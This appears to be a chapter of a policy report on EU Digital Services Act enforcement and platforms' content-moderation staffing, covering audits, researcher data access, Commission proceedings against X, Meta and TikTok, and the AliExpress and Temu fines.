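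*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reviews the first 19 audits, which the platforms received in 2024. Article 42(2) requires platforms to publish figures on moderation staff. Auditors found X "not compliant" with this duty, YouTube and Snapchat "partly compliant", and TikTok "in compliance". They found Facebook and Instagram "partly compliant" with a more general duty to report on moderation, in part because Meta had not reported its restrictions on users' ability to earn money.

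These verdicts are about disclosure, so a platform with three moderators could comply with Article 42(2) by reporting that it has three. Articles 16(6), 34 and 35 cover whether its staff are adequate, and the auditors mostly gave no useful answer on that question.

In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) found that the auditors of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on Articles 34 and 35 because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO recommends this approach because, it says, the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

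X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, found X in breach of its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, partly because X had not properly examined how its moderation influenced those risks. FTI could not confirm that X had kept the required supporting documents. X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then replaced FTI with BDO.

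BDO audited X for August 2024 to June 2025 and gave no view on ten provisions under investigation, including Articles 16(6), 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1). Its overall opinion was "negative", but it said the result would have been "positive with comments" without those ten. BDO therefore found no breach of the duty to report staff figures, which X had failed in another firm's audit a year earlier. X may have improved its reporting, or the two firms may have applied different standards.

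Overall audit opinions are poor evidence because one negative conclusion is enough to make the whole opinion negative. Gjorgjiev (2026) counts 19 platforms with negative overall opinions in the second round. KPMG (2026), which performs these audits, found that the share of negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%.

#### Platforms choose and pay their auditors

Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions. To limit this problem, the law bars fees that depend on the result, excludes firms that sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and lets a firm audit the same platform for at most ten consecutive years. A platform can still replace a critical auditor after one year, as X did. Changing auditors is lawful and can protect independence, so the switch alone does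 not prove that X was seeking a more favourable audit. However, the timing and the refusal to act on FTI's findings make that explanation plausible.

Even a critical auditor may miss a contradiction. FTI found that X had met its duty to file statements of reasons in the Transparency Database. But X reported 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms in its transparency report, while its filings in the database recorded no use of automation. Zornetta suggests that FTI checked whether X filed statements, not whether they were accurate.

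A case handler should use an audit mainly to find gaps in a platform's records and then request the documents directly, from the auditor if necessary. A positive audit verdict on staff reporting is weak evidence that a platform has enough moderators.

### Access for researchers

Researchers can investigate questions that would take officials too long, such as how many threats in Danish nobody reviewed. To get internal data under Article 40, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They can apply to the home coordinator or the one in their own country, but the home coordinator decides. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* sets the technical conditions and procedures.

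A platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request. It can do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it must propose an alternative. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. A request for moderators' hours by language should qualify, because researchers are allowed to study whether a platform's measures against systemic risks are adequate. The platform would probably object that the hours are a trade secret, and weekly totals for each language would be a reasonable compromise.

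Civil society groups can get data that is already public on a platform without belonging to a university, and they can use it to sample posts and check how long violations stay online. Both routes are slower than an information request. Researchers cannot fine a platform, but one that refuses lawful access can be fined for breaching Article 40.

People outside these groups can ask the Commission for documents it holds, with mixed results. The Commission refused to release X's risk assessment report, including the parts X had redacted in the published version, citing a general presumption against disclosure. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, confirmed that this was maladministration, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

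### Recognising a weak answer

The easiest weak answer to spot is a global total given in place of an EU figure. If X's 1,059 moderators divided their time according to the EU's share of its users, the EU would get the equivalent of about 125 full-time moderators. By this rough estimate, the global total would overstate X's EU moderation team about eightfold.

Platforms also give accurate answers that don't address the question. When the concern was a coordinated campaign, for example, TikTok cited its 95 moderators. Comparisons with rivals have the same weakness, since the platform with the most Romanian-speaking moderators may still have too few.

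Missing records are also informative. LinkedIn's first auditor could not reach a conclusion on the company's transparency reporting because LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems that produced the figures. X told FTI that it had assessed data-related risks separately, but it did not produce the assessment. A company that cannot show how it arrived at a staff figure may not know whether the figure is right, and a regulator can reasonably ask how the company concluded that its staffing was adequate.

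The best protection is to ask for records in a form that officials can add up. A good request on staffing would cover each official language, week by week, and ask for:

- hours spent reviewing EU content, by employees and by contractors
- notices and complaints received, decided and still waiting
- the slowest tenth of waiting times as well as the median
- how often a second reviewer overturned a decision
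- requests for more staff that managers refused

Officials can then recalculate the totals and compare them with the transparency report. Auditors did this with the fashion retailer Zalando's reports. They applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different numbers from the ones it had published.

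## Proceedings, commitments and fines against social networks

Only the Commission can run the formal procedure needed to make a platform change how it handles systemic risks. By early December 2026 it had fined one social network, X, for misleading design and poor transparency. It had still not decided whether X had enough moderators, a question it raised when it opened the case in December 2023.

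### The steps of a case

The Commission may open proceedings under Article 66 of the DSA as soon as it suspects a breach. National coordinators must then send it what they know about the suspected breach. Opening proceedings is not a finding against the platform, and the act sets no deadline for finishing them.

Article 70 allows the Commission to order interim measures based on an apparent breach if users face an urgent risk of serious damage. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, a dated record of its cases against very large platforms and search engines, shows one threat to use this power against a social network. On 22 April 2024 the Commission announced that it intended to impose interim measures over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days and made a binding commitment in August to withdraw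 them. A comparable staffing emergency would arise if a platform dismissed its last Estonian-speaking moderators a few weeks before an Estonian election.

Unless there is an emergency, the Commission next issues preliminary findings, in which it explains the suspected breach and the remedies it is considering. The platform may examine the case file and must be given at least 14 days to reply in writing. The Commission also consults the board of national coordinators. It can then close the case, accept commitments or adopt a non-compliance decision.

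Commitments under Article 71 end that part of the case without a finding of breach. The Commission can reopen it if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the company supplied misleading information. Article 71 does not limit what a company may offer, so a platform could promise a fixed number of reviewers for each language, which would then bind it. That is probably the only way a specific headcount could become compulsory under the DSA.

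A non-compliance decision orders the platform to correct the breach within a reasonable period. The Commission can add a fine if the company acted intentionally or negligently. The fine does not go to victims, but users who suffered damage may seek compensation separately (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024).

A platform that breaches one of the extra duties of very large services enters enhanced supervision under Article 75. It must write an action plan that includes an independent audit of its corrections. The board has a month to give its opinion on the plan, and the Commission then has a month to decide whether the plan is good enough. In a staffing case, a breach of Article 35, on reducing risks, would therefore lead to an action plan, and an auditor would have to check whether the new moderators were in place. A breach of Article 16(6), on handling notices, would lead only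 to an order to comply, because that duty also applies to ordinary platforms.

A platform that still does not comply can face a penalty for every day of delay. The Commission can also ask the home state's coordinator to seek a court order restricting access to the platform for four weeks, which the court may extend. For X, TikTok and Meta, this would be an Irish court. The Commission can request a restriction only if all other powers have failed and the breach causes serious harm and involves a criminal offence that threatens people's lives or safety. A shortage of moderators would hardly ever meet these conditions by itself.

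### The ceilings in euros

The ceilings are shares of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). That is about €163 billion at the exchange rate in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), which converts €120 million to $137 million.

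| Conduct | Ceiling | For turnover of €163 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the DSA, interim measures or commitments | 6% of annual turnover | €9.8 billion |
| Giving misleading information or refusing an inspection | 1% of annual turnover | €1.6 billion |
| Continuing not to comply | 5% of average daily turnover, per day | €22 million a day |

These amounts apply if the Commission counts the whole group, as Stokel-Walker does. The ceilings could be much lower if it counts only the subsidiary that provides TikTok in the EU.

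Tonneau and colleagues estimated that preventing 80% of exposure to German-language hate on Twitter would cost $21 million a year. ByteDance would pay more than that for one day at the maximum penalty. Once daily penalties began, a company of that size would save nothing by refusing to hire moderators. The Commission's list, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no daily penalty against a social network.

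The only fine against a social network, €120 million for X, was fairly heavy relative to X's own revenue. It was about 4% of the $3.4 billion projection Meyer gave for 2023, or two thirds of the 6% maximum. The comparison is rough, because the Commission would have used a later year and may have counted revenue beyond X's.

### X: a fine for transparency

Meyer reported that when the case began in December 2023, the Commission planned to focus on X's moderation resources and its volunteer scheme, Community Notes. X then had 81 moderators who spoke German, 20 who spoke Spanish, and one each for Polish and Dutch. Two years later, it had about half as many for German and none for Polish or Dutch.

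The Commission suspected X of breaches in five areas: risk management, content moderation, deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. Its preliminary findings of 12 July 2024 and its €120 million fine of 5 December 2025 covered only the last three. Its objection to X's design was that anyone could now buy the blue checkmarks that had once marked verified accounts. Regulators said this could expose users to scams and manipulation, according to Cook and Chan.

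X then came under enhanced supervision for advertising and data access. Under the plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve its public archive of advertisements and give eligible researchers free access to public data, and its terms will no longer forbid them to collect that data automatically. The board of national coordinators judged the plan insufficient as a whole in June, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it in July after clarifying several points for X to follow. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the measures and must then submit an audit.

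The plan does not cover moderators, but it could still help with the staffing question, because researchers with free access to posts can measure how long threats stay online in different languages. The board's objection is also relevant to any future plan on staffing, because a weak audit would leave the Commission relying on X's own account of whom it had hired.

X and Musk are asking the General Court, the EU court that hears such challenges first, to annul the decision. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) lists two cases, one by X's companies and one by Musk personally. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Their ruling may clarify how the Commission must run cases under the DSA, but it is unlikely to define adequate moderation, because the fine did not depend on whether X's moderation was adequate.

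#### Illegal content and Grok

The Commission has widened its inquiry into X's handling of illegal content and systemic risks, which remains open. On 26 January 2026 it announced an investigation into Grok, the AI chatbot on X, and into the recommender system that chooses which posts people see.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. None of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X could dispute that legal reading, and the Commission had made no decision by 3 December.

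The Grok case also involves staffing. Internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users worldwide. Designing safeguards is different work from moderation, so the usual staffing ratios do not apply. But two or three people could hardly have tested every new image feature before launch, and Article 34 requires platforms to assess features likely to have a critical impact on their risks. If the Commission decides that X should have assessed Grok, it could also ask whether X assigned enough staff to the work. That case would be narrower and probably easier than one about all of X's moderation.

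### Why X's staffing has produced no decision

Almost three years after opening the case, the Commission had issued no preliminary finding on X's moderation resources. Its list of enforcement steps gives no reason for this, so any explanation is partly inference.

The most likely explanation is that the transparency breaches were easier to prove than understaffing. Officials can search the advertising archive, buy a checkmark or read X's terms without the company's help. To find X understaffed under Article 35, they have to assess all of its measures together, including its software and Community Notes.

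The facts have also kept changing. X cut its moderation team by more than half in two years and added Grok during that time, so officials who had finished analysing one version of the system would have had to start on the next. This explains less than the difficulty of proof does, because cutting moderators should make a finding against X easier to support.

Politics may also have slowed the case. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before the first fine, attributes the slow pace partly to the law's complexity and partly to tension with the United States during trade negotiations and the war in Ukraine. The Commission did eventually fine X, but political pressure may have led officials to begin with the grounds that were hardest to challenge.

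The undecided case also weakens the other checks on X, since neither Ireland's coordinator nor the auditor BDO has ruled on the provisions under investigation. FTI's critical first audit is the only judgement on whether X's moderators are sufficient that anyone with official access to its records has published in almost three years.

The Commission can formally close an investigation when it finds no basis for continuing, but its list shows no closure for X, so X cannot treat the silence as approval. The five-year limit for imposing fines starts only when a continuing breach ends, so the Commission can still penalise X for understaffing that dates back to 2023.

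### Meta: easier reporting with the same staff

The Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. Its preliminary findings of 24 October 2025 concerned how people report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram and how they contest moderation decisions, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. Reporting required unnecessary steps, and the Commission objected to "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage users, as the American Society of International Law explains. Many people gave up before finishing a report, so Meta never learned of the content. People who appealed could not explain why or attach evidence.

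On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- People will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20.
- Meta will fill in the web address of the post and the name of a signed-in user automatically.
- People can choose a category such as fraud instead of giving a legal explanation.
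- Meta will remove manipulative wording, such as advice to consult a lawyer before reporting.
- People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files.

Meta has four months, until the end of March 2027, to comply with its commitments, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. If it fails, the Commission can fine it for breaking them without proving that the old reporting forms were unlawful.

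None of these commitments concerns the number, languages or training of moderators, although they will probably create more work. In the earlier staffing example, 43 people handled 400,000 notices in six months. If the simpler form increased notices by half, the work would take 64 people. Reading the explanations and files would also make appeals take longer. If each appeal took 25 minutes instead of 15, 20,000 appeals would occupy about 11 people instead of six. Meta could handle some of this extra work by using software to group duplicate reports or by moving staff from other work. Otherwise, the queue would grow.

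Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored monitors online censorship, wants Meta to explain who will check the evidence that people attach and how much of this work will be automated. Her question matters because the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. She told Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (roughly, "Meta makes superficial improvements"), that her group had documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year, over 360 of them in EU countries. The account holders described their attempts to get redress under the DSA as largely unsuccessful. These people chose to contact a campaign group, so the figures cannot show how often appeals to Meta fail.

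The Commission told Ströbele Romero that ending the proceedings did not mean Meta complied with all the rules on reporting, and it reserved the right to open new proceedings. It currently has no open case on Meta's moderation or complaint handling, which should leave the Irish coordinator free to examine how Meta handles notices unless the Commission opens a new case. Someone with evidence of slow decisions in one language could therefore send it to the Irish coordinator or to the coordinator in their own country, which would pass it on.

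A Commission spokesman presented the agreement as a success because the DSA is meant to change how platforms design their services and behave. The agreement gives users something within months that a contested fine might have delayed for years. But a commitment produces no ruling on what the law requires, so officials who later challenge slow appeals will have no precedent to cite.

### The move towards design and children

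Most of the main findings against social networks in 2026 have concerned the services' design. In February the Commission preliminarily found that features such as TikTok's infinite scroll could keep people watching on "autopilot". Stokel-Walker reported that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

In July the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Facebook and Instagram. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) cites infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, and criticises Meta for not adequately assessing their effects on wellbeing. In August, after Meta agreed to limits on teenagers' use in some US states, a Commission spokesman said "the ball is in Meta's court" and that Brussels expected an offer, according to The Local's *EU demands Meta to protect our kids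 after US settlement* (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* of 6 November concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's main feed, in which recommendations draw a person deeper into one kind of content. The Commission considers this a danger to children and vulnerable users. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

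In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) sees the same focus on children's safety and addictive design. Design is a practical target for a regulator because officials can observe infinite scroll from outside, and switching it off works the same way in every language. A demand for moderators needs separate evidence for each language. If the feed shows harmful posts to fewer people, the platform may also need fewer reviewers to achieve the same protection. Design cases can therefore reduce the staffing problem, but they don't solve it, because some harmful content, such as a threat sent to one person, doesn't depend on recommendations.

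Meta's advertising case of 3 December 2026 comes closer to a demand for staff. The Commission preliminarily found that millions of scam advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU, and that Meta's first four yearly risk assessments showed it had learned little from the problem. Training and resources for reviewers are only one of the Commission's six suggested remedies, so Meta could respond mainly by verifying advertisers. But if a final decision or a commitment includes the remedy for reviewers, it would set a precedent for linking review staff at a social network to a specific risk.

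### Counting the months

The table lists the main cases discussed so far against X, TikTok and Meta. Durations run from the opening of proceedings to the result or, for open cases, to 5 December 2026, rounded to the nearest month.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, advertising, data access | Dec 2023 | July 2024 | Fine, Dec 2025 | 24 |
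| X: illegal content and moderation resources | Dec 2023 | None | Open | 36 |
| X: Grok | Jan 2026 | None | Open | 10 |
| TikTok Lite | Apr 2024 | None | Commitments, Aug 2024 | 3 |
| TikTok: advertising archive | Feb 2024 | May 2025 | Commitments, Dec 2025 | 22 |
| TikTok: "For You" feed | Feb 2024 | Nov 2026 | Open | 34 |
| Meta: reporting and appeals | Apr 2024 | Oct 2025 | Commitments, Nov 2026 | 31 |
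| Meta: scam advertisements | Apr 2024 | Dec 2026 | Open | 31 |
| Meta: addictive design | May 2024 | July 2026 | Open | 31 |

In July 2024, Euronews' *How has the Digital Services Act been enforced one year on* (2024) suggested that findings against Meta, TikTok and AliExpress could follow later that year. The first, against TikTok, did not come until May 2025.

Delay does the most harm around elections. X's case has been open since before the June 2024 European Parliament elections, and a finding now could not repair anything that went wrong then. Ströbele Romero reported that Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, has urged the Commission to finish its inquiries into recommender systems before the next important votes.

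The usual defence of slow proceedings is that a hasty decision may fail in court, and that losing a case on staffing would discourage others for years. Platforms have a right to see the evidence and answer it, and some case files contain thousands of internal documents. Another defence is that companies often change while a case is running, which makes the date of the final decision less important. TikTok changed its rewards app in two days, and its advertising archive less than seven months after the findings. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* describes promises to show whole advertisements and update the archive faster.

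Neither defence fits X's moderation staffing very well. The company kept cutting its team during the investigation, so the proceedings did not produce the change that a decision would have ordered. Rights of defence also cannot explain why the Commission has not issued preliminary findings on staffing, since X's right to reply begins only when it receives them. The Commission could have issued a partial finding, for example on one language in which X had no reviewer and many unanswered notices.

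### US pressure and the charge of censorship

The US government has openly sided with X. On 24 September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's and Musk's cases at the General Court. Cook and Chan noted that it was the department's second intervention in three months for a company owned by Musk. In December 2025 the State Department had already announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, who had led the early talks with Twitter, and on four campaigners, including the two heads of HateAid. It accused them of pushing American platforms to censor.

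In response to the court application, the Commission said that it had a solid case and that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, answered the claim that the DSA exists to punish American companies by noting that the list of very large platforms also includes Chinese ones. The fines support that answer, since 86% of the €870 million total is from two Chinese-owned marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, according to Scott's *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (2026).

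The same figures could also mean that the Commission punishes companies whose government is less likely to retaliate against the EU. Three fines are too few to show which explanation is right. The marketplaces also differ from social networks in selling goods, and unsafe products are easier to test than posts. A decision against X on Grok or illegal content would be better evidence, because the Commission would have to make it despite American objections on a subject close to speech.

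The charge of censorship does not fit the fine against X, because X can correct its checkmarks, advertising archive and data access without deleting any post. Meta's commitments should help people whose posts it removed wrongly. A decision on moderation staff would be more open to the charge, because officials would be pressing a company to review more of what people write. They could weaken the objection by relying on notices of illegal content and by counting wrongful removals, as well as missed threats, as evidence of understaffing.

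Vergnolle warns that if the Commission cannot act firmly on child abuse images, where illegality is least in doubt, it will do worse with contested material. Staffing falls between the two, because the Commission can establish as fact that a Danish notice waited a month but must judge how many moderators a network needs for disinformation.

### The evaluation of the act

The DSA itself could now change. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a call for evidence for its evaluation of the law, inviting trusted flaggers, users and researchers to respond by 22 January 2027. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists notices, complaints, out-of-court disputes and codes of conduct among the subjects. It does not mention moderation staff or the staffing figures in transparency reports, but the list is open-ended, and evidence about slow handling of notices bears directly on staffing.

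Scott doubts the exercise will achieve much because its short window spans the Christmas holidays. The Commission also plans targeted consultations and aims to finish by November 2027. Organisations that have recorded how long their notices waited in each language could submit those records now. They could also propose that platforms report waiting times and moderators' hours by language.

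## The AliExpress decision on staffing

The Commission has not said whether X has enough moderators, but it has examined staffing at the marketplace AliExpress. On 20 July 2026 it fined the company €550 million for breaching Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require it to assess and reduce systemic risks. AliExpress belongs to the Chinese group Alibaba and has 193 million users in the EU. The fine is the largest under the DSA so far, and several of the findings concern the company's reviewers and their workload.

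The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) is a short summary. CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, published a translation of the fuller press release. Neither text gives the number of moderators at AliExpress or the number of listings they had to review. Other platforms can learn from these texts how the Commission reasons about staffing, but not what ratio of moderators to listings it would accept.

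### An assessment that ignored the workload

AliExpress had not adequately assessed whether it had enough staff to review products that might be illegal. According to the press release, the company overestimated how well its system detected and removed such products. It therefore did not realistically account for the imbalance between its moderators and their workload.

A company that slightly overestimates how many illegal listings its software catches can greatly underestimate how many moderators it needs. Suppose sellers post 100,000 illegal listings in a month and the company believes its software catches 95% of them. It would expect 5,000 to remain for people to find through notices and spot checks. If the software catches only 80%, 20,000 remain, and the planned team has four times the expected work.

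Reviewers sometimes had only "tens of seconds" to judge whether a product met EU standards, according to Graphic Online's *AliExpress fined record €550m by EU for failing to stop sale*. Giving each product three minutes instead of 30 seconds would take six times as many reviewers. An assessment that recorded the time per product would have raised the question of whether anyone can check a toy's safety that quickly.

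The company's assessment also relied on a single quantitative measure, which covered only part of its moderation. The Commission objected that this measure did not show whether the system stopped illegal products from appearing or reappearing in a similar form. The public accounts don't identify the measure, but a single figure can mislead. A count of removed products, for example, rises both when moderation improves and when sellers post more illegal goods.

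Officials then compared the company's view of its system with their own tests. They found that AliExpress had recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them, and that millions of products had reappeared after being flagged as illegal, some of them staying online for more than a month. To make this part of its case, the Commission only had to show that the company had no sound basis for believing it had the right number of moderators, without calculating that number itself.

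### Two checks with too few people

Under Article 35, the Commission also found that AliExpress had too few staff for two particular jobs. One was checking that products were listed in the right category. Some categories carry stricter requirements than others, and dishonest sellers deliberately choose the wrong one to avoid them. AliExpress's controls failed to catch miscategorised products before publication.

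The other was brand authorisation, a mandatory check meant to keep counterfeits off the site. The Commission found it "ineffective and understaffed" (PPC Land, 2026). Sellers could get around it, for instance by listing counterfeits of a fashion label as unbranded.

In both cases the Commission tied the shortage to a specific task and to the abuse that followed. Such a finding is much more useful to an investigator than a complaint about total headcount, because a company can't answer it by pointing to thousands of moderators who do other work.

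The European Commission divided the fine between the two articles, the German technology site ComputerBase reported. The table sets out the findings under each.

| Breach | Fine | Findings about staff | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 34, failure to assess risks | €110 million | No realistic comparison of moderators with workload | One inadequate measure; poor analysis of recommendations and advertising |
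| Article 35, failure to reduce risks | €440 million | Too few people to check categories; understaffed brand authorisation | Detected products online for weeks; weak penalties for sellers |

The public accounts don't show how much of either amount relates to staff, but the split suggests that a company pays much more for leaving a risk in place than for describing it badly. The €110 million is still the more interesting figure for staffing cases, because the Commission could prove much of that breach from AliExpress's own risk reports for 2023 and 2024, its replies to information requests, and tests.

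The whole fine was about 0.45% of Alibaba's annual revenue of €122 billion, far below the 6% ceiling, but it is large next to the cost of reviewers. It equals $629 million, enough to pay about 20,000 full-time reviewers for a year at the German wage of $15.15 an hour that Tonneau and colleagues used. Unless AliExpress was short of many thousands of people, understaffing probably cost it more than it saved.

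### From the first questions to the action plan

The Commission sent AliExpress formal requests for information in November 2023 and January 2024. On 14 March 2024 it opened proceedings over suspected breaches of ten articles of the Digital Services Act, including those on notices, complaints and access for researchers (European Commission, 2024).

On 18 June 2025, the European Commission made binding the commitments AliExpress had offered on most of the concerns in the case. They included the company's "verification, monitoring and detection systems" for certain risks, according to the Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025). The same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings on what the commitments did not resolve, the assessment and reduction of risks from illegal products. In those findings, it already criticised the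 resources AliExpress gave to moderation, according to AlternativeTo's *EU Commission takes action against AliExpress for DSA violations*.

*EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that the Commission found the commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification. A social network's offer to improve its staffing would have the same weakness if it promised only "adequate resources". The network could avoid this by stating how many hours qualified moderators will work in each language and letting an auditor check the rosters.

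In March 2026 a Commission official said that a non-compliance decision was possible. Members of the European Parliament had noticed discrepancies between AliExpress's claims and the Commission's data, according to *AliExpress could face digital rulebook non-compliance decision, EU official says* (Tar, 2026). The Commission fined AliExpress in July, 28 months after opening proceedings. By then, X's case had been open for 31 months without preliminary findings on staffing. AliExpress's commitments probably sped up its case by leaving officials with two articles to argue about instead of ten.

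AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit an action plan. If it filed on the last day, the Commission's decision is due around 20 December, after the board gives its opinion. ComputerBase reported that the company will have twelve months to make the changes, which would give it until late 2027. By early December, neither the plan nor the board's opinion seemed to be public.

#### AliExpress's reply

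AliExpress called the fine "disproportionate". It said it had invested "substantial resources" in assessing and reducing risk, and that the decision ignored its "sound risk management framework" and its improvements. It also said it had worked with the Commission to meet its "evolving expectations" (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

The complaint about evolving expectations is partly justified, because the DSA sets no staffing ratio and does not specify how companies should measure moderation. The Commission partly conceded this by treating the law's novelty as a reason to reduce the fine. But Article 34 already required platforms to examine their moderation, and a company could compare its reviewers' hours with their workload without guidance from the Commission.

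AliExpress's improvements are a weaker argument because the Commission counted the breach as lasting at least until June 2025. Moderators hired later could help the company's action plan but could not undo the breach. In the statements news outlets quoted, AliExpress gave no number of moderators and did not address the claim about "tens of seconds".

Oelofse and Graphic Online reported that AliExpress said it would appeal, while Engadget's *AliExpress hit with record $629 million fine* quoted the company as "considering all available options". A company has two months and ten days after notification to ask the General Court to annul a decision, so the deadline probably passed around the end of September. No case had been made public by early December, though the court can take weeks to publish one. A case could produce the first judgment on how a platform must assess its own staffing.

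### The Temu fine

In May 2026 the Commission had fined Temu, another Chinese-owned marketplace, €200 million under the same Article 34. According to Kurzy.cz's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about the e-commerce sector rather than specific evidence. The Commission's evidence indicated that EU shoppers were very likely to come across illegal items on the site.

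AliExpress seems to be the first company the Commission has fined under the DSA partly because of its moderation staff. X's fine in 2025 was about design and transparency, and staffing does not appear to have been a ground for Temu's fine.

A social network that justified its moderation team by pointing out that its rivals employ as many people would be making a mistake similar to Temu's, because that comparison contains no evidence about its own posts. The size of the fines offers less guidance. Temu's fine for a poor risk assessment was nearly twice the €110 million that AliExpress received for the same breach, although AliExpress has more EU users. The Commission also weighs the gravity and duration of each breach, so there is no standard fine.

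### How far the reasoning carries to a social network

Articles 34 and 35 apply to Facebook and X just as they do to AliExpress. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reads the decision as a warning to very large platforms in general that they must be able to show, with robust evidence and meaningful metrics, that they have properly assessed their risks and acted on them.

The decision's reasoning on risk assessment applies to social networks almost unchanged, because it concerns what a company knew about its own system. The Commission would have to show that the network called its moderation adequate without comparing the number of reviewers with their workload, or that it relied on its software more than the evidence justified. It would not have to prove that any particular post was illegal. X looks vulnerable because its first auditor criticised its assessment on this point, although X may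 have improved its later assessments.

The finding about "tens of seconds" should also worry social networks, whose moderators reportedly work at a similar pace. Working this fast is a problem mainly for notices that require legal judgement, not for spam or nudity.

The reasoning on reducing risks is harder to apply to social networks, because officials can test goods more easily than speech. A laboratory can establish that a toy contains a banned chemical, and the EU runs a rapid alert system, Safety Gate, that lists dangerous products. There is no such list for threats or hate speech, and even trained native speakers often disagree about what is hateful. Some goods are also hard to judge, and a reviewer may be unable to identify a counterfeit from a photograph, but the brand's owner can usually determine whether the item is genuine.

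Violations are also much rarer among posts than among products. In earlier EU checks on large shopping sites, 65% of the cosmetics and 63% of the food supplements did not comply with the rules. Those checks may have concentrated on suspicious goods, but when rates are that high, a small sample can reveal a problem in a marketplace. On Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, an official who wanted 100 hateful tweets from a random sample would have to read about 34,500 tweets, and would need several people to judge each one.

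#### Wrongful removals

All the evidence the Commission used against AliExpress concerned illegal products that stayed up. A social network could improve on that measure just by deleting more, so the same test would also have to count wrongful removals. A seller whose lawful toy is removed by mistake loses some sales, but removing a lawful post restricts its author's freedom of expression.

A marketplace can also hold back a listing until someone has checked its category or brand. A social network could hardly do this with ordinary posts, and Article 8 of the DSA forbids authorities to impose a general duty to monitor what users publish. Advertisements are different because a network takes money for them and can review them before they appear. The Commission's preliminary findings of December 2026 on scam advertisements at Meta are therefore the closest parallel to the AliExpress decision.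 Verifying an advertiser is much like authorising a seller to use a brand, and a regulator can ask how many people do this work.

Copies of material that a network has already removed as illegal are another close parallel. Whether a known child abuse image has been reposted is a question of fact, like whether a banned toy has been relisted, and doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

#### Volume, speed and language

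Reviewing 500 million posts a day, at 30 seconds each, would take nearly a million people, so social networks rely on software to select posts for human review. The Commission's approach to AliExpress would expose a network that hid a staff shortage by sending its reviewers too few posts, because officials looked at what the detection system missed as well as at the reviewers' workload.

Removal speed matters more for posts than for goods. AliExpress left detected products online for weeks, which is a clear failure because a listing can attract buyers the whole time. Posts on X spread much faster, so the useful measure there is how many people saw a post before its removal. Time online, the measure for marketplaces, works better for YouTube.

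The largest gap in the AliExpress reasoning is language, as the press release mentions no languages. Most product safety rules are the same across the EU, and a reviewer can check many listings without knowing much about the buyer's country. A social network, however, would have to compare staff with workload separately for each language.

Outside evidence will probably matter as much for social networks as it did in the AliExpress case. The Commission used information from third parties in that decision, and the Dutch regulator, ACM, stressed that users' reports remain important (*European Commission imposes fine of 550 million euros on AliExpress*). Jahangir notes that the board of national coordinators found, in its July 2026 risk report, that outsiders consistently identified risks that platforms' own assessments had missed.

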